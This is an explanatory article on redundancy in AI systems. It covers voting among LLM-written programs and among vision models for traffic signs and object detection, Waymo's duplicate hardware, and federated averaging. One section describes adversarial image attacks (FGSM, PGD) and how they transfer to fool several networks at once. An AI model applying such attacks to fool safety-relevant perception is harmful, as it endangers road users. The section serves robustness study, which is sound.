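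Voting removed every failure that occurred in only one program, and these were more than half of the total. It had little effect on the circle fault. 18 of the 48 programs fail on those 419 inputs, so the inputs' difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense is 0.375. The majority is wrong on them in 31% of groups of three, and would still be wrong in 27% of groups of five drawn from the same programs.

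The same fault explains why voting barely reduces the number of failures at the 95th percentile, from 429 to 419. The maximum, however, falls from 10,469 to 419, so voting protected well against choosing one very bad program.

The 68% of groups that never failed are also weaker evidence for diversity than they seem. Of these 11,844 groups, 10,296 contain at least two of the 27 programs that never failed, and two perfect programs outvote the third whatever it outputs. Only the other 1,548 groups succeeded because their faulty members failed on different inputs.

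Voting reduced failures by a factor of about three in the 2026 experiment, compared with about 19 in Knight and Leveson's, based on the counts they published in 1986. (The rounded rates in their 1990 reply give 17.) The agents' single programs failed about half as often as the students', but their groups of three failed more than three times as often as the students' groups.

The circle fault makes the majority vote wrong in 5,406 of the three-program groups. In 4,590 of these, one program has the right answer but the other two outvote it. A system that abstained whenever its programs disagreed, instead of taking a majority vote, would catch all of those cases. In the remaining 816, about 5% of all groups, all three programs make the mistake, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal it.

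### Whether the specification is to blame

All the agents worked from one specification, so its wording may have misled them in the same way. Derek Jones notes in *Reliability via N-version programming?*, on Shape of Code, that people often explain shared mistakes this way but that he knows of no published study of it. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification.

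Their own fault analysis supports this only in part. It identifies one ambiguity in how to compare angles. The specification doesn't say whether a program should test the interior angle or the complementary angle on the other side. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not with the required comparison function, which treats nearly equal numbers as equal. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason, but the ambiguity probably accounts for only 10 of the 429 shared inputs. The circle fault accounts for the rest, and it is hard to blame on wording, because whether three points fit inside a circle is a clear question and the agents used the wrong formula to answer it.

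Jones also has objections to comparing the agents with the students. The agents whose programs failed the acceptance test had no opportunity to fix them, so the 48 programs are only those that were good enough at the first attempt. And while the agents' failure rates look much lower than those of 1986, later studies with human programmers also had much lower rates, which suggests to Jones that the 1986 figures were high because the programmers were students. (His expected counts for each language differ from the published ones. For Python he has 57 coincident failures where Ron and colleagues have 24. But he also finds more than 420 actual ones in every language.)

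### Redundancy effectiveness

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) provides better evidence on the role of the specification. It used 224 programming-contest problems, each with a precise statement and a single correct behaviour. Twelve models each wrote five solutions for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. About two-thirds of these tests were edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

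If two programs fail independently, one failing *F*₁ of *T* tests and the other *F*₂, the expected number of shared failures is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. An average of 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than this on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases. Models can therefore fail together even without ambiguous wording.

Nogueira and colleagues also introduced a measure of how much this overlap costs. They define reliability as the share of problems on which a program, or a group that votes, passes every test. Redundancy effectiveness is then the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually achieves:

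redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability of the vote under independence − average reliability of its members).

Suppose single programs solve 88% of problems and a vote among them solves 90%, but would solve 93% if their failures were independent. Voting gains 2 of the 5 percentage points it would gain with independent failures, so its effectiveness is 0.4. An effectiveness of zero means voting gained nothing, and a negative value means it made results worse.

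In the study, voting raised reliability from 88% for single programs to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. Redundancy effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, so more than half of the possible gain was lost in both cases. Groups of three from a single model had an effectiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.44 for groups that mixed models. Mixing languages raised effectiveness from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44.

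A similar calculation works for the repeat of the 1986 experiment, using failures per million inputs instead of problems solved. If the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have had about 0.3 failures, so the vote achieved 66% of the possible gain, or 29% if the worst program is left out. The lower figure is close to what Nogueira and colleagues found for groups from a single model, even though Ron and colleagues mixed 23 models.

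Mixing models also means including weaker ones. The study's strongest pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 97% reliability, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. No combination did better than the best single model. In Hatton's comparison between several versions and one good one, these results favor the one good model. The repetition of the 1986 experiment also supports this, since none of the eleven accepted Codex programs ever failed. But a developer has to know which model is best before relying on it alone. A program with the circle fault had a 92% chance of passing the 200 acceptance cases, so developers could hardly use that test to tell it from a perfect program.

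Nogueira and colleagues deliberately left out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, and they did not test the largest frontier models. Their figures therefore describe mid-sized models on problems that those models found moderately difficult. The figures may also understate how much the programs have in common. When Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand, they found that 34 programs had failed in 16 different patterns on a problem that asked whether values on a grid were connected. Most of the 34 had the same underlying flaw, which was that they relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged. These programs looked diverse on the tests used, but other tests might have made them all fail together.

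### Pairs of programs from models and people

A second July 2026 study, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues), is more favourable to diversity. It used only three short contest tasks, but for each task the researchers requested 24,800 programs from 14 models. They compared these with programs that people had submitted to an online contest site before AI-written code became common, between 935 and 15,295 per task.

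In this experiment, a pair of programs counted as failing only if both were wrong on the same test. This criterion suits a reactor shutdown system in which either program can trigger the shutdown, but it is more lenient than a vote. The benefit of pairing was measured as the average failure rate of single programs divided by the average failure rate of pairs. If programs fail independently at an average rate *p*, this ratio is 1/*p*.

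| Task and failure rate of single programs | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

On both tasks, pairing a human program with a model's program worked better than pairing two human programs or two models' programs, and in some groups of programs the ratio exceeded the figure expected if failures were independent. Human and model programs often failed different tests. On 3n+1, about 43% of the human programs failed each of 3,725 tests that only about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs failed. On the third task, Factors and Factorials, many of the models' programs failed tests that fewer human programs failed, possibly because their output did not match the exact format required.

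These ratios can be large even without any diversity of failure, because Almeida and colleagues compared programs at very low failure rates by removing the least reliable ones until most of those left were perfect. Suppose that 1% of programs contain a fault, and all of those contain the same one. Both programs in a random pair are faulty only once in 10,000 times, so pairs fail 100 times less often than single programs, even though the faulty programs always fail together. The gains were much smaller before this filtering. Pairs of model-written programs failed at most about five times less often than single ones, and pairs with one human-written program failed about 2 to 15 times less often, depending on the task.

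Almeida and colleagues also warn that a weak partner can make the improvement from pairing look enormous, because its frequent failures raise the average failure rate for single programs. When they paired human programs with those of smaller open models on 3n+1, the ratio exceeded 2.9 million, but they attribute nearly all of the pair's reliability to the human program.

The two July studies also disagree about mixing programming languages. Nogueira and colleagues found that it helped only slightly, whereas Almeida and colleagues consider it one of the most effective measures. On 3n+1, with single programs failing once in 20,000 tests, pairing a model's C++ program with a model's Java program gave a ratio of 44,378. That is more than twice the 20,000 expected if the programs failed independently, and human pairs in the same two languages reached only 193. The studies probably disagree because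 the value of a second language depends on which faults remain. A program in another language may avoid faults that come from how the first language handles large numbers or memory. The circle fault, however, was a mistake about geometry, and agents made it in Pascal, Python and Rust.

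## Several vision models in one vehicle: traffic signs and object detection

Engineers train a vision model to recognise stop signs using labelled photographs instead of a written specification. Its mistakes come mostly from those photographs and the learning method. N-version machine learning applies N-version programming to such models. Several models do the same task in one system, or one model processes several images of the same scene, and a voter combines the answers.

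The approach goes back to two 2019 papers by Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba, although a 2018 design had already combined three neural networks to steer a vehicle. *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) distinguishes model diversity (using different models) from input diversity (using different inputs, such as images from two cameras at different angles). Knight and Leveson's experiment had no input diversity, since every program received the same radar data. Input diversity can help because a vision model that misses a pedestrian in one image may find the pedestrian in another taken half a metre to the left.

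Let α be the share of the better model's errors that the other model also makes, and let *b* be the chance that a model which is wrong about one image is also wrong about a second image of the same scene. If the better model errs at rate *f*, then

P(two models are both wrong about one image) = α*f*

P(the better model is wrong about both of two images) = *bf*.

Machida's example assumes that each model is wrong 20% of the time, with α = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4. Two models given the same image are then both wrong 10% of the time, and one model given two images is wrong about both 8% of the time. If each model receives its own image, both are wrong 5.5% of the time, compared with 4% if they failed independently. (Machida's final formula gives 6% because of an algebra error.) The calculation counts the system as failing only if both answers are wrong, although a voter that receives two different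 answers cannot determine which is right.

### What each source of diversity can fix

| Source of diversity | Shared mistakes it can remove | Mistakes that stay shared |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture or learning algorithm | Errors caused by the way one design processes images | Gaps and wrong labels in the common training data |
| Training data | Gaps that only one dataset has | Gaps in every dataset, such as no signs under snow |
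| Altered copies of one image | Errors on images near the border between two classes | Signs the model never learned, details missing from the original image |
| A second camera | A dirty lens, an object hidden from one angle | Signs the model never learned, fog in front of both cameras |
| Another kind of sensor | Darkness, glare, patterns designed to fool a camera | Faults in the software that combines the sensors |

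Waymo's newest robotaxis rely on lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar where a camera's view is limited, according to CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026). These sensors can reveal a pedestrian in the dark, but they are little help in reading the number on a speed limit sign, so the vehicles still depend mostly on cameras for that task.

Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, varied the algorithm, the network architecture and the input images when classifying photographs of Belgian traffic signs. The main model was a convolutional neural network, a type of network that looks for small patterns anywhere in an image. It misclassified 3 of the 45 stop signs in the test set. Machida then shifted each image by two pixels, rotated it by 20 degrees or added noise. None of these changes corrected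 any of the three errors, and the network classified only 13 of the 45 stop signs correctly in both the original and all three altered versions. A simpler network without convolutional layers got all 45 right but made almost twice as many errors over the whole test set.

Altered copies did help with some other signs. Across all 62 types of sign, the network was wrong about 5.2% of the original images, but it was wrong about all four versions of an image only 3.5% of the time. Using altered copies also doesn't require a second model, so Machida recommends trying it first. Training models on different data is harder to arrange, because engineers usually want all the data they have for their best model.

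### When the majority outvotes the best model

Machida used the coverage of a group of models, the share of inputs that at least one model gets right, as a measure of what they could achieve together. The remaining share, which every model gets wrong, is the all-wrong rate. Combining the convolutional network with a random forest and a support vector machine reduced the all-wrong rate on traffic signs to 3.4%. But a majority vote among these three models is correct only if at least two of them are right.

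Machida's published counts imply that a majority vote would have raised the error rate on the 2,520 test images from 5.2%, for the convolutional network alone, to 9.1%. The network alone made 130 errors. The vote would have corrected 9 of them, where the other two models were both right, and introduced 109 new ones, where the other two were both wrong. If the three models had failed independently, the vote would have lowered the error rate to 2.9%.

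Machida did calculate the vote for handwritten digits, and it was also less reliable than the convolutional network, with 193 errors in 10,000 images compared with 109. A vote among three neural networks of different designs did better, because none of them was much worse than the others. The published counts imply 90 errors for this vote and 89 for the best network alone.

Machida concluded from this that, in general, a majority vote of three models beats the best of them only if the inputs that only the best model gets wrong outnumber those that only it gets right. Developers can check this condition on test data before they build the system. Even where it fails, Machida considers a vote worthwhile when nobody knows in advance which model is best.

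### Weighting models by the danger of their errors

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, but some misread signs are much more dangerous than others. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, gave every possible confusion between two signs a severity score. Harmless confusions score 0, those with minor effects 1, and those that could cause a serious accident 10. The risk of a model is its average severity score over all test images, including zeros for correct answers, and

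safety score = 1 / (1 + risk).

The study used three image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on the same German traffic signs. EfficientNetB0 made 17 severe and 27 minor errors on 6,315 test images. Severe errors count ten times as much as minor ones, so its risk was (17 × 10 + 27)/6,315 = 0.031, and its safety score was 97.0%.

Gao and colleagues set each network's weight in inverse proportion to its risk on a separate half of the test data. EfficientNetB0 received 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. A weighted vote on labels is pointless with these weights, because EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total and always wins. Gao and colleagues recommend weighted soft voting, in which the system takes a weighted average of the networks' probabilities for each possible sign and chooses the sign with the highest average.

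| System | Accuracy | Safety score | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.2% | 91.3% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.4% | 96.0% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.1% | 97.0% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 96.7% | 16 | 56 |
| Unweighted average of probabilities | 98.3% | 97.1% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted average of probabilities | 98.4% | 97.9% | 11 | 24 |

(The paper gives 17 severe errors for the majority vote, but its safety score fits only 16.)

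The majority vote was slightly less accurate than EfficientNetB0, as in Machida's experiments. The weighted average was best on every measure, but it made only six fewer severe errors than EfficientNetB0. When Gao and colleagues divided the test data differently, it made only two fewer (14 compared with 16).

To see how the weights can matter, suppose a sign has a speed limit of 60 and the networks give these probabilities:

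| Answer | AlexNet | VGG16 | EfficientNetB0 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (correct) | 15% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| 80 (minor error) | 25% | 30% | 60% | 47% |
| 120 (severe error) | 60% | 50% | 10% | 28% |

Two of the three networks rank 120 highest, so a majority vote would let the car drive at twice the speed limit. An unweighted average also selects 120, by a narrow margin. The weighted average selects 80, which is still wrong but much less dangerous.

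This works only because the network with the highest weight made the milder error. If the 80 and 120 rows were swapped, the majority would choose 80 and the weighted average would choose 120. The weights reflect how dangerous each network's past errors were, but the voter doesn't consider how dangerous the current answers are. A more direct rule would use the averaged probabilities to choose the answer with the lowest expected severity.

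The safety score also depends on the severity table, which has some questionable entries. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a general danger sign counts as harmless, although a driver must stop only at the stop sign.

### Images altered to fool a model

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, and then changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the harmful direction:

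altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the image).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time and keeping the total change to any pixel within ε. It is usually a much stronger attack.

An image altered to fool one model often fools others too. Part of the reason is that many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of an image's *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of *m*, changing every pixel by ε in the harmful direction moves the total by *n*ε*m*. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 0.03 the total moves by about 92*m*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by less than 2*m*.

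If a second model has weights of similar size, and 75% of them have the same sign as the first model's, three quarters of the changes push its total in the harmful direction and one quarter push it back, so the total still moves by about 46*m*. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in roughly this way. Networks that learn the same task from the same photographs also tend to rely on similar features, so a different architecture gives only partial protection.

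FGSM did little damage in the tests by Gao and colleagues. With ε = 0.03, it lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on German traffic signs from 98.2% to 97.3%. PGD with the same ε lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy to 55.5%, VGG16's to 56.8% and AlexNet's to 46.9%.

The voting systems scored between 61% and 62% under PGD, but they don't seem to have received the same altered images as the single networks. EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the weight, so it should decide every weighted vote on labels, yet that vote was right 60.7% of the time. Gao and colleagues do not specify which network the images were meant to fool. But if the weights stayed close to the published ones, the weighted vote on labels shows how EfficientNetB0 would have done alone on the voting systems' images.

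Gao and colleagues also obtained a set of weights from the language model GPT-4o, which allows a second comparison. No network has more than half of the total weight, so any two that agree outvote the third. When all three disagree, the weighted vote uses EfficientNetB0's prediction, while the study's ordinary majority vote uses AlexNet's.

| Rule, under PGD with ε = 0.03 | Accuracy | Severe errors |
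|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 decides alone | 60.7% | 62 |
| Majority, AlexNet decides if all differ | 61.7% | 338 |
| Majority, EfficientNetB0 decides if all differ | 60.9% | 63 |
| Weighted average of probabilities | 62.2% | 48 |

The weighted average gained only 1.5 percentage points over EfficientNetB0 and made 14 fewer severe errors. It helped more on a second dataset, of Arabic signs, where it made 15 severe errors compared with 49. Gao and colleagues call the system's robustness exceptional, but the weighted average misread 38% of the altered German signs, and their main comparison is with AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks.

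The two majority rules differ only when all three networks disagree, so defaulting to AlexNet explains the 275 extra severe errors. The default hardly matters on ordinary images, where three-way disagreements are rare, but under attack it mattered far more than the choice between voting and using one network.

An attacker who knows about all three networks could also calculate the gradient of their combined output and use it to alter an image to fool all three at once. The study did not test this kind of attack, so its results may overstate how well voting protects against a well-informed attacker.

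### Voting on boxes

A sign classifier gives one label per image, so votes are easy to count. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" or "person", and different detectors may return lists of different lengths. Before counting votes, the system has to work out which boxes refer to the same object.

The usual measure of overlap between two boxes is intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Nagao and Machida (2026) used a threshold of 0.5 in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. Two 10 by 10 boxes offset sideways by 3 units have a ratio of 70/130, or 0.54, and count as the same object if their labels match. If the offset is 4 units, the ratio is 60/140, or 0.43, and the system treats them as two objects with one vote each.

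The system must also decide what to do when only some detectors report an object. Nagao and Machida compared three rules. The affirmative rule keeps every object that any detector reports, which reduces missed objects but keeps false detections. The unanimous rule keeps only objects that all detectors report, which reduces false detections but misses more objects. The consensus rule keeps objects that at least half of the detectors report. Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking needlessly, but needless braking on a motorway is also dangerous.

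Because the rule affects the result so much, Nagao and Machida proposed two measures that do not depend on it. For each image, they list every real object and every false detection by any detector. A detector makes an error if it misses an object on the list or reports a false one. Then

Cov_OD = 1 − (average share of items on which all detectors are wrong)

Cer_OD = 1 − (average share of items on which at least one detector is wrong).

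Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. Machida's earlier measures, which count an image as correct only if a detector finds everything in it, would both be zero. Nagao and Machida present Cov_OD as the highest reliability any voting rule could reach with these detectors, and Cer_OD as the lowest.

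However, Cov_OD can rise when the detections get worse. If one of the detectors also reports a car that doesn't exist, the list grows to four items. The dog is still the only item that both detectors get wrong, so Cov_OD rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Some of the increase in Cov_OD from adding detectors may therefore come from new false detections.

Nagao and Machida tested the measures on images from a driving simulator. They ran one detector, YOLOv8n, on images from up to five front cameras, and separately ran up to five different detectors on the same camera image. They also calculated mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 1 that rises as more objects are found and falls with false detections.

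| System | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | mAP, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| One detector, five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |
| Four detectors, one camera | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| Five detectors, one camera | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Adding cameras raised Cov_OD but made the output worse under every rule, partly because Nagao and Machida judged all the detections against the view from the centre camera. The same car appears in a slightly different place in another camera's image, and a camera 30 centimetres to one side scored below 0.4 on its own. A real vehicle would have to convert the boxes to common coordinates before combining them.

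Adding different detectors worked better, though not always. Four detectors under the consensus rule scored 0.609, compared with 0.588 for RetinaNet, the best single detector in the table's group of five. Adding SSD, a weaker fifth detector, lowered the score. Nagao and Machida also tried all 35 groups of three from a larger set of seven detectors. Under the consensus rule, which for three detectors is a majority vote, none of these groups beat RetinaNet alone.

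Similar designs tended to make the same mistakes. Three detectors from the YOLO family together had a Cov_OD of 0.869, while two detectors of different designs, FCOS and SSD, reached 0.929. Across the 35 groups, Cov_OD correlated with mAP under both the affirmative rule (0.72) and the consensus rule (0.61). But the group with the highest Cov_OD had an mAP of only 0.557 under the consensus rule, lower than that of FCOS alone.

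Nagao and Machida recommend adding a detector that has a low Cer_OD with each of those already in the system, because this shows that it behaves differently from them. An inaccurate detector would also have a low Cer_OD, so developers need to check accuracy as well. The results come from one simulated town, and the study left out more advanced ways of merging bounding boxes.

### Duplicated brakes, steering and computers

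Self-driving cars also have duplicate hardware, mainly to protect against random faults such as a broken motor or a cut wire. Waymo's cars, for example, have duplicate brakes, steering and inertial sensors, and Waymo (2017) also listed backups for power and computing. According to Waymo, either steering system can take over if the other fails, and separate power sources keep the critical driving systems running through a single power failure.

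Waymo (2026) compares its onboard computer to two independent engines that normally work as one unit, but either can take over if the other has a fault. This design protects the car from a failed chip, but not from the mistakes of a vision model that runs on both halves of the computer. The system also has to detect a fault before it switches to the other half, and it wouldn't register a confident misreading on working hardware as a fault.

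One of the backups that Waymo describes may also catch mistakes in perception. Independent collision-avoidance systems scan the road immediately ahead of and behind the car, and slow or stop the car if the main system does not detect or respond to an object in the car's path. How well they protect against systematic faults depends on how much their sensors and software differ from those of the main system. Because they respond to objects in the car's path, they cannot correct a misread speed limit.

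## Federated learning: how many clients train one model

Federated learning combines the work of many machines during training to produce a single model, whereas a voting system combines the answers of several models every time it makes a decision. Google researchers introduced federated learning for phones, which hold text and photographs that are useful for training but that their owners may not want to upload. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) described the usual algorithm, federated averaging. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reported that this algorithm and its variants were still among the most popular in practice.

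### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random sample of clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client trains the model on its own data by gradient descent, repeatedly moving every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the model's error. It then returns the difference between its trained parameters and the ones it received. The server averages these differences, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the model. The next round starts from the updated model.

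If *w*ₜ is the model at the start of round *t*, and client *k* has *n*ₖ examples and returns the difference Δₖ, the new model is

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + (Σ *n*ₖΔₖ) / (Σ *n*ₖ),

where both sums run over the clients that reported back. Suppose the model has just one parameter, currently 1.00, and the server samples three clients:

| Client | Examples | Parameter after local training | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
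|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.40 | +0.40 | 10% | +0.04 |
| B | 300 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 30% | −0.06 |
| C | 600 | 1.20 | +0.20 | 60% | +0.12 |

The contributions add up to +0.10, so the new parameter is 1.10. The round still succeeds if A or C drops out. Without A, the server averages the other two and gets 1.07, which is nearly the same. Without C, it gets 0.95, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction.

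(The formula above follows Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*. The one that McMahan and colleagues originally printed sums over all clients, sampled or not. Taken literally, it counts a missing client's parameters as zero, so losing C would give 0.38.)

Averaging the parameters of two networks can produce a useless model, because the networks may do the same job with their internal units in a different order. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging therefore gives every client the same starting model in each round. However, all clients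 must train the same architecture, so the method rules out the variety of designs that helps a panel of models fail on different inputs.

### Phones that drop out

In 2019, Bonawitz and colleagues described Google's production system, which then had about 10 million phones active each day and up to 10,000 taking part at once. A phone trained only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as Wi-Fi, and it stopped if any of these conditions ended. On average, 6% to 10% of the phones in a round dropped out because of computing errors, network failures or a change in these conditions.

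To allow for dropouts and slow phones, the server invited 130% of the phones it needed. For a round that needed 300, it would invite 390. If 10% of those dropped out, 351 would remain, and the server could close the round without waiting for the slowest 51. If too few phones reported in time, it abandoned the round and started again from the last completed model. In logs of about 1.5 million training sessions from one group of phones, 75% ended with a successful upload and 2% with an interruption. In another 22%, the phone finished its work but reported after the server had closed the round. Most of that waste was deliberate, since 30 of every 130 invited phones were surplus.

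One model trained with the system predicts the next word on Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. It had about 1.4 million parameters. Training took 3,000 rounds over five days and used data from 1.5 million users. The model's first suggestion was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for an older, simpler model. It performed as well as a similar network that Google had trained on its own servers with other data.

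### Which clients training can do without

The system can ignore a missing phone because other phones have similar data. McMahan and colleagues tested how much this matters by dividing images of handwritten digits among 100 clients in two ways. In one, they shuffled the images first, so that all the clients had similar data. In the other, they sorted the images by digit, so that most clients had examples of only two digits. They then counted the rounds that a convolutional network needed to reach 99% accuracy:

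| Clients sampled per round | Rounds, similar data | Rounds, two digits per client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 956 |
| 10 | 18 | 206 |
| 20 | 18 | 200 |
| 50 | 18 | 261 |
| 100 | 16 | 97 |

Training with ten clients per round worked almost as well as training with all 100 when the clients had similar data, but it took more than twice as many rounds when their data differed.

The server chose the absent clients at random in this experiment, so every client took part sooner or later. If a client stays away, the model may miss what only that client's data covers. *MimiC* (2023) gives an example with five clients and ten classes of data, where each client has examples of only four classes. If clients 2 and 5 drop out, the update contains nothing about classes 4 and 5. Redundancy among clients therefore depends on overlap in their data, unlike voting, which depends on the models making different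 mistakes.

This is a greater concern for hospitals and banks than for phones. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) describes federations of organisations as having between two and a hundred members, all of which are expected to take part throughout. In experiments reported in *Keep It Simple* (2023), reducing participation by 75% lowered accuracy by less than 15%, but the loss depended on which clients were missing. One client's absence caused most of the loss and had a larger effect than the absence of two others. The paper attributes such differences to how much data a client has and how many classes it covers.

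Phones don't drop out at random either. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's system, which trained a language model across nearly 100 million devices. Slow devices very often had the most training examples, so a server that discarded late updates lost data from its heaviest users. Inviting surplus devices and ignoring the late ones raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by 53% for clients in the 99th percentile. Meta instead accepted each update whenever it arrived and weighted it partly by how outdated its starting model was. This avoided the bias and trained the model almost five times faster.

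Google has since moved the training off the phones. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, compared the old and new systems on a Japanese language model for Gboard. Over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available to the old system at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. The server never gave work to 20.5 million of the others, and the remaining 6.5 million received work but never finished it.

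In the new system, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them once. Programs in sealed areas of Google's processors, which even the operator cannot look into, decrypt the examples and train the model on them. The system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Interruptions rarely prevented an upload, because phones had far less to do. This solves much of the drop-out problem but gives up the original promise that the data never leave the device. The system instead guarantees that only certain programs may read the data, and outsiders can check this guarantee. The models trained so far are small, with at most 10 million parameters.

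### One model on every device

When training ends, the server sends the same model to all the clients (Lo, Paik and Lu, 2022, *Decision Models for Selecting Architectural Patterns for Federated Machine Learning Systems*). If a fleet of cars trains a model that misreads snow-covered stop signs, every car misreads them. Even cars that recorded such signs get the faulty model, because their recordings may have had too little influence on the average.

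An operator can look for defects before it releases the model. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, Google first compares a newly trained model with alternatives in live trials, using several measures of how well it serves users. Such trials are good at finding a model that is worse for everyone. But a defect that makes 1% of users type 10% more slowly lowers the average speed by only 0.1%, so engineers could easily miss it unless they looked at that group separately.

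Alternatively, the clients can keep their local models separate and let them vote. Suppose three hospitals each train a model to answer a yes-or-no question about a scan, and each model is wrong 15% of the time. A federated model trained on all three hospitals' data, three times as much, is wrong 5% of the time. If the local models fail independently, their majority vote is wrong 6.1% of the time, so the federated model is slightly better, but it gives no sign of which answers are wrong. If the hospitals instead accept an answer only when all three local models agree, they accept a wrong answer on 0.3% of scans and have to send 38% to a doctor. The vote would do worse than this if some scans were hard for every model.

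A vote can completely overrule one bad model, but in federated averaging a bad model shifts the shared model in proportion to the amount of data its client trained on. Handling faulty or malicious updates requires other aggregation rules.

Voting requires each local model to be able to do the whole task. In the experiment with two digits per client, only about a fifth of the clients had any examples of a given digit. The rest could not have recognised it, so the right answer could not have won a majority among separately trained models. Federated averaging still reached 99% accuracy with the same clients.

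### Clients that pull the average apart

Averaging sometimes works less well when clients' data differ. If clients train for many steps before the server averages their models, each model moves toward the one that best fits that client's own data, which researchers call client drift. The average of those models is generally not the best model for all the data together.

Take a model that predicts *y* = *wx*, and two clients with equal amounts of data. All of the first client's examples have *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, so its best value of *w* is 2. All of the second client's examples have *x* = 3 and *y* = 12, so its best value is 4. A small change in *w* affects the second client's predictions three times as much, and with squared errors it therefore counts nine times as much. The best value for the pooled data is

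*w* = (1 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 10 = 3.8.

But if both clients train until they reach their own best value, they return 2 and 4, and the server sets *w* to 3 in every round. The average squared error is then 5.0, compared with 1.8 at the best shared value, even though neither client dropped out and both had clean data. If the clients took only one small step between averages, *w* would settle at 3.8, but the server would need many more rounds to get there.

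McMahan and colleagues saw both effects with the handwritten digits. When clients with similar data took five steps per round instead of one, the number of rounds needed fell from 626 to 179. The same change raised the number from 483 to 1,000 when each client had images of only two digits. With smaller batches of images and about 300 steps per round, these clients needed 229 rounds, so extra local work can still help when clients' data differ.

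With other data, drift lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training. *Benchmarking Federated Learning and Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification* (2026) reports tests of 3D shape recognition with five clients that held different mixtures of classes. After 20 rounds of five local passes each, federated averaging reached 58.5% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for a model trained on all the data in one place. FedProx, a variant that penalises clients for moving too far from the shared model, reached 71.0%. The best method tested reached 76.3%.

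Skewed data does not always cause this loss. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases in photographs, federated averaging was about 98% accurate even at the strongest of three levels of skew. FedProx made no real difference there, and a strong penalty made the results slightly worse. The paper's explanation is that all the clients took part in every round and made only one pass over their data, which left little room for drift. They also started from a model already trained on general images, which may have helped. McMahan and colleagues found a case where differences between the clients' data made training faster. A model learning to predict the next character in Shakespeare needed 41 rounds when each client had the lines of one role, and 192 when the lines were shuffled among clients. They suspected that a few roles with a lot of text made local training especially useful.

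An averaged model can also fail on particular classes without losing what the clients learned about them. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) describes image models whose accuracy on some classes fell almost to zero when the clients' data was severely skewed. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal values still told the classes apart much better than the models' outputs did, and retraining only the final layer restored part of the accuracy. At least in these models, some of the damage was in the last step from internal values to answer, which is easier to repair than missing knowledge.

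### How a rare group disappears

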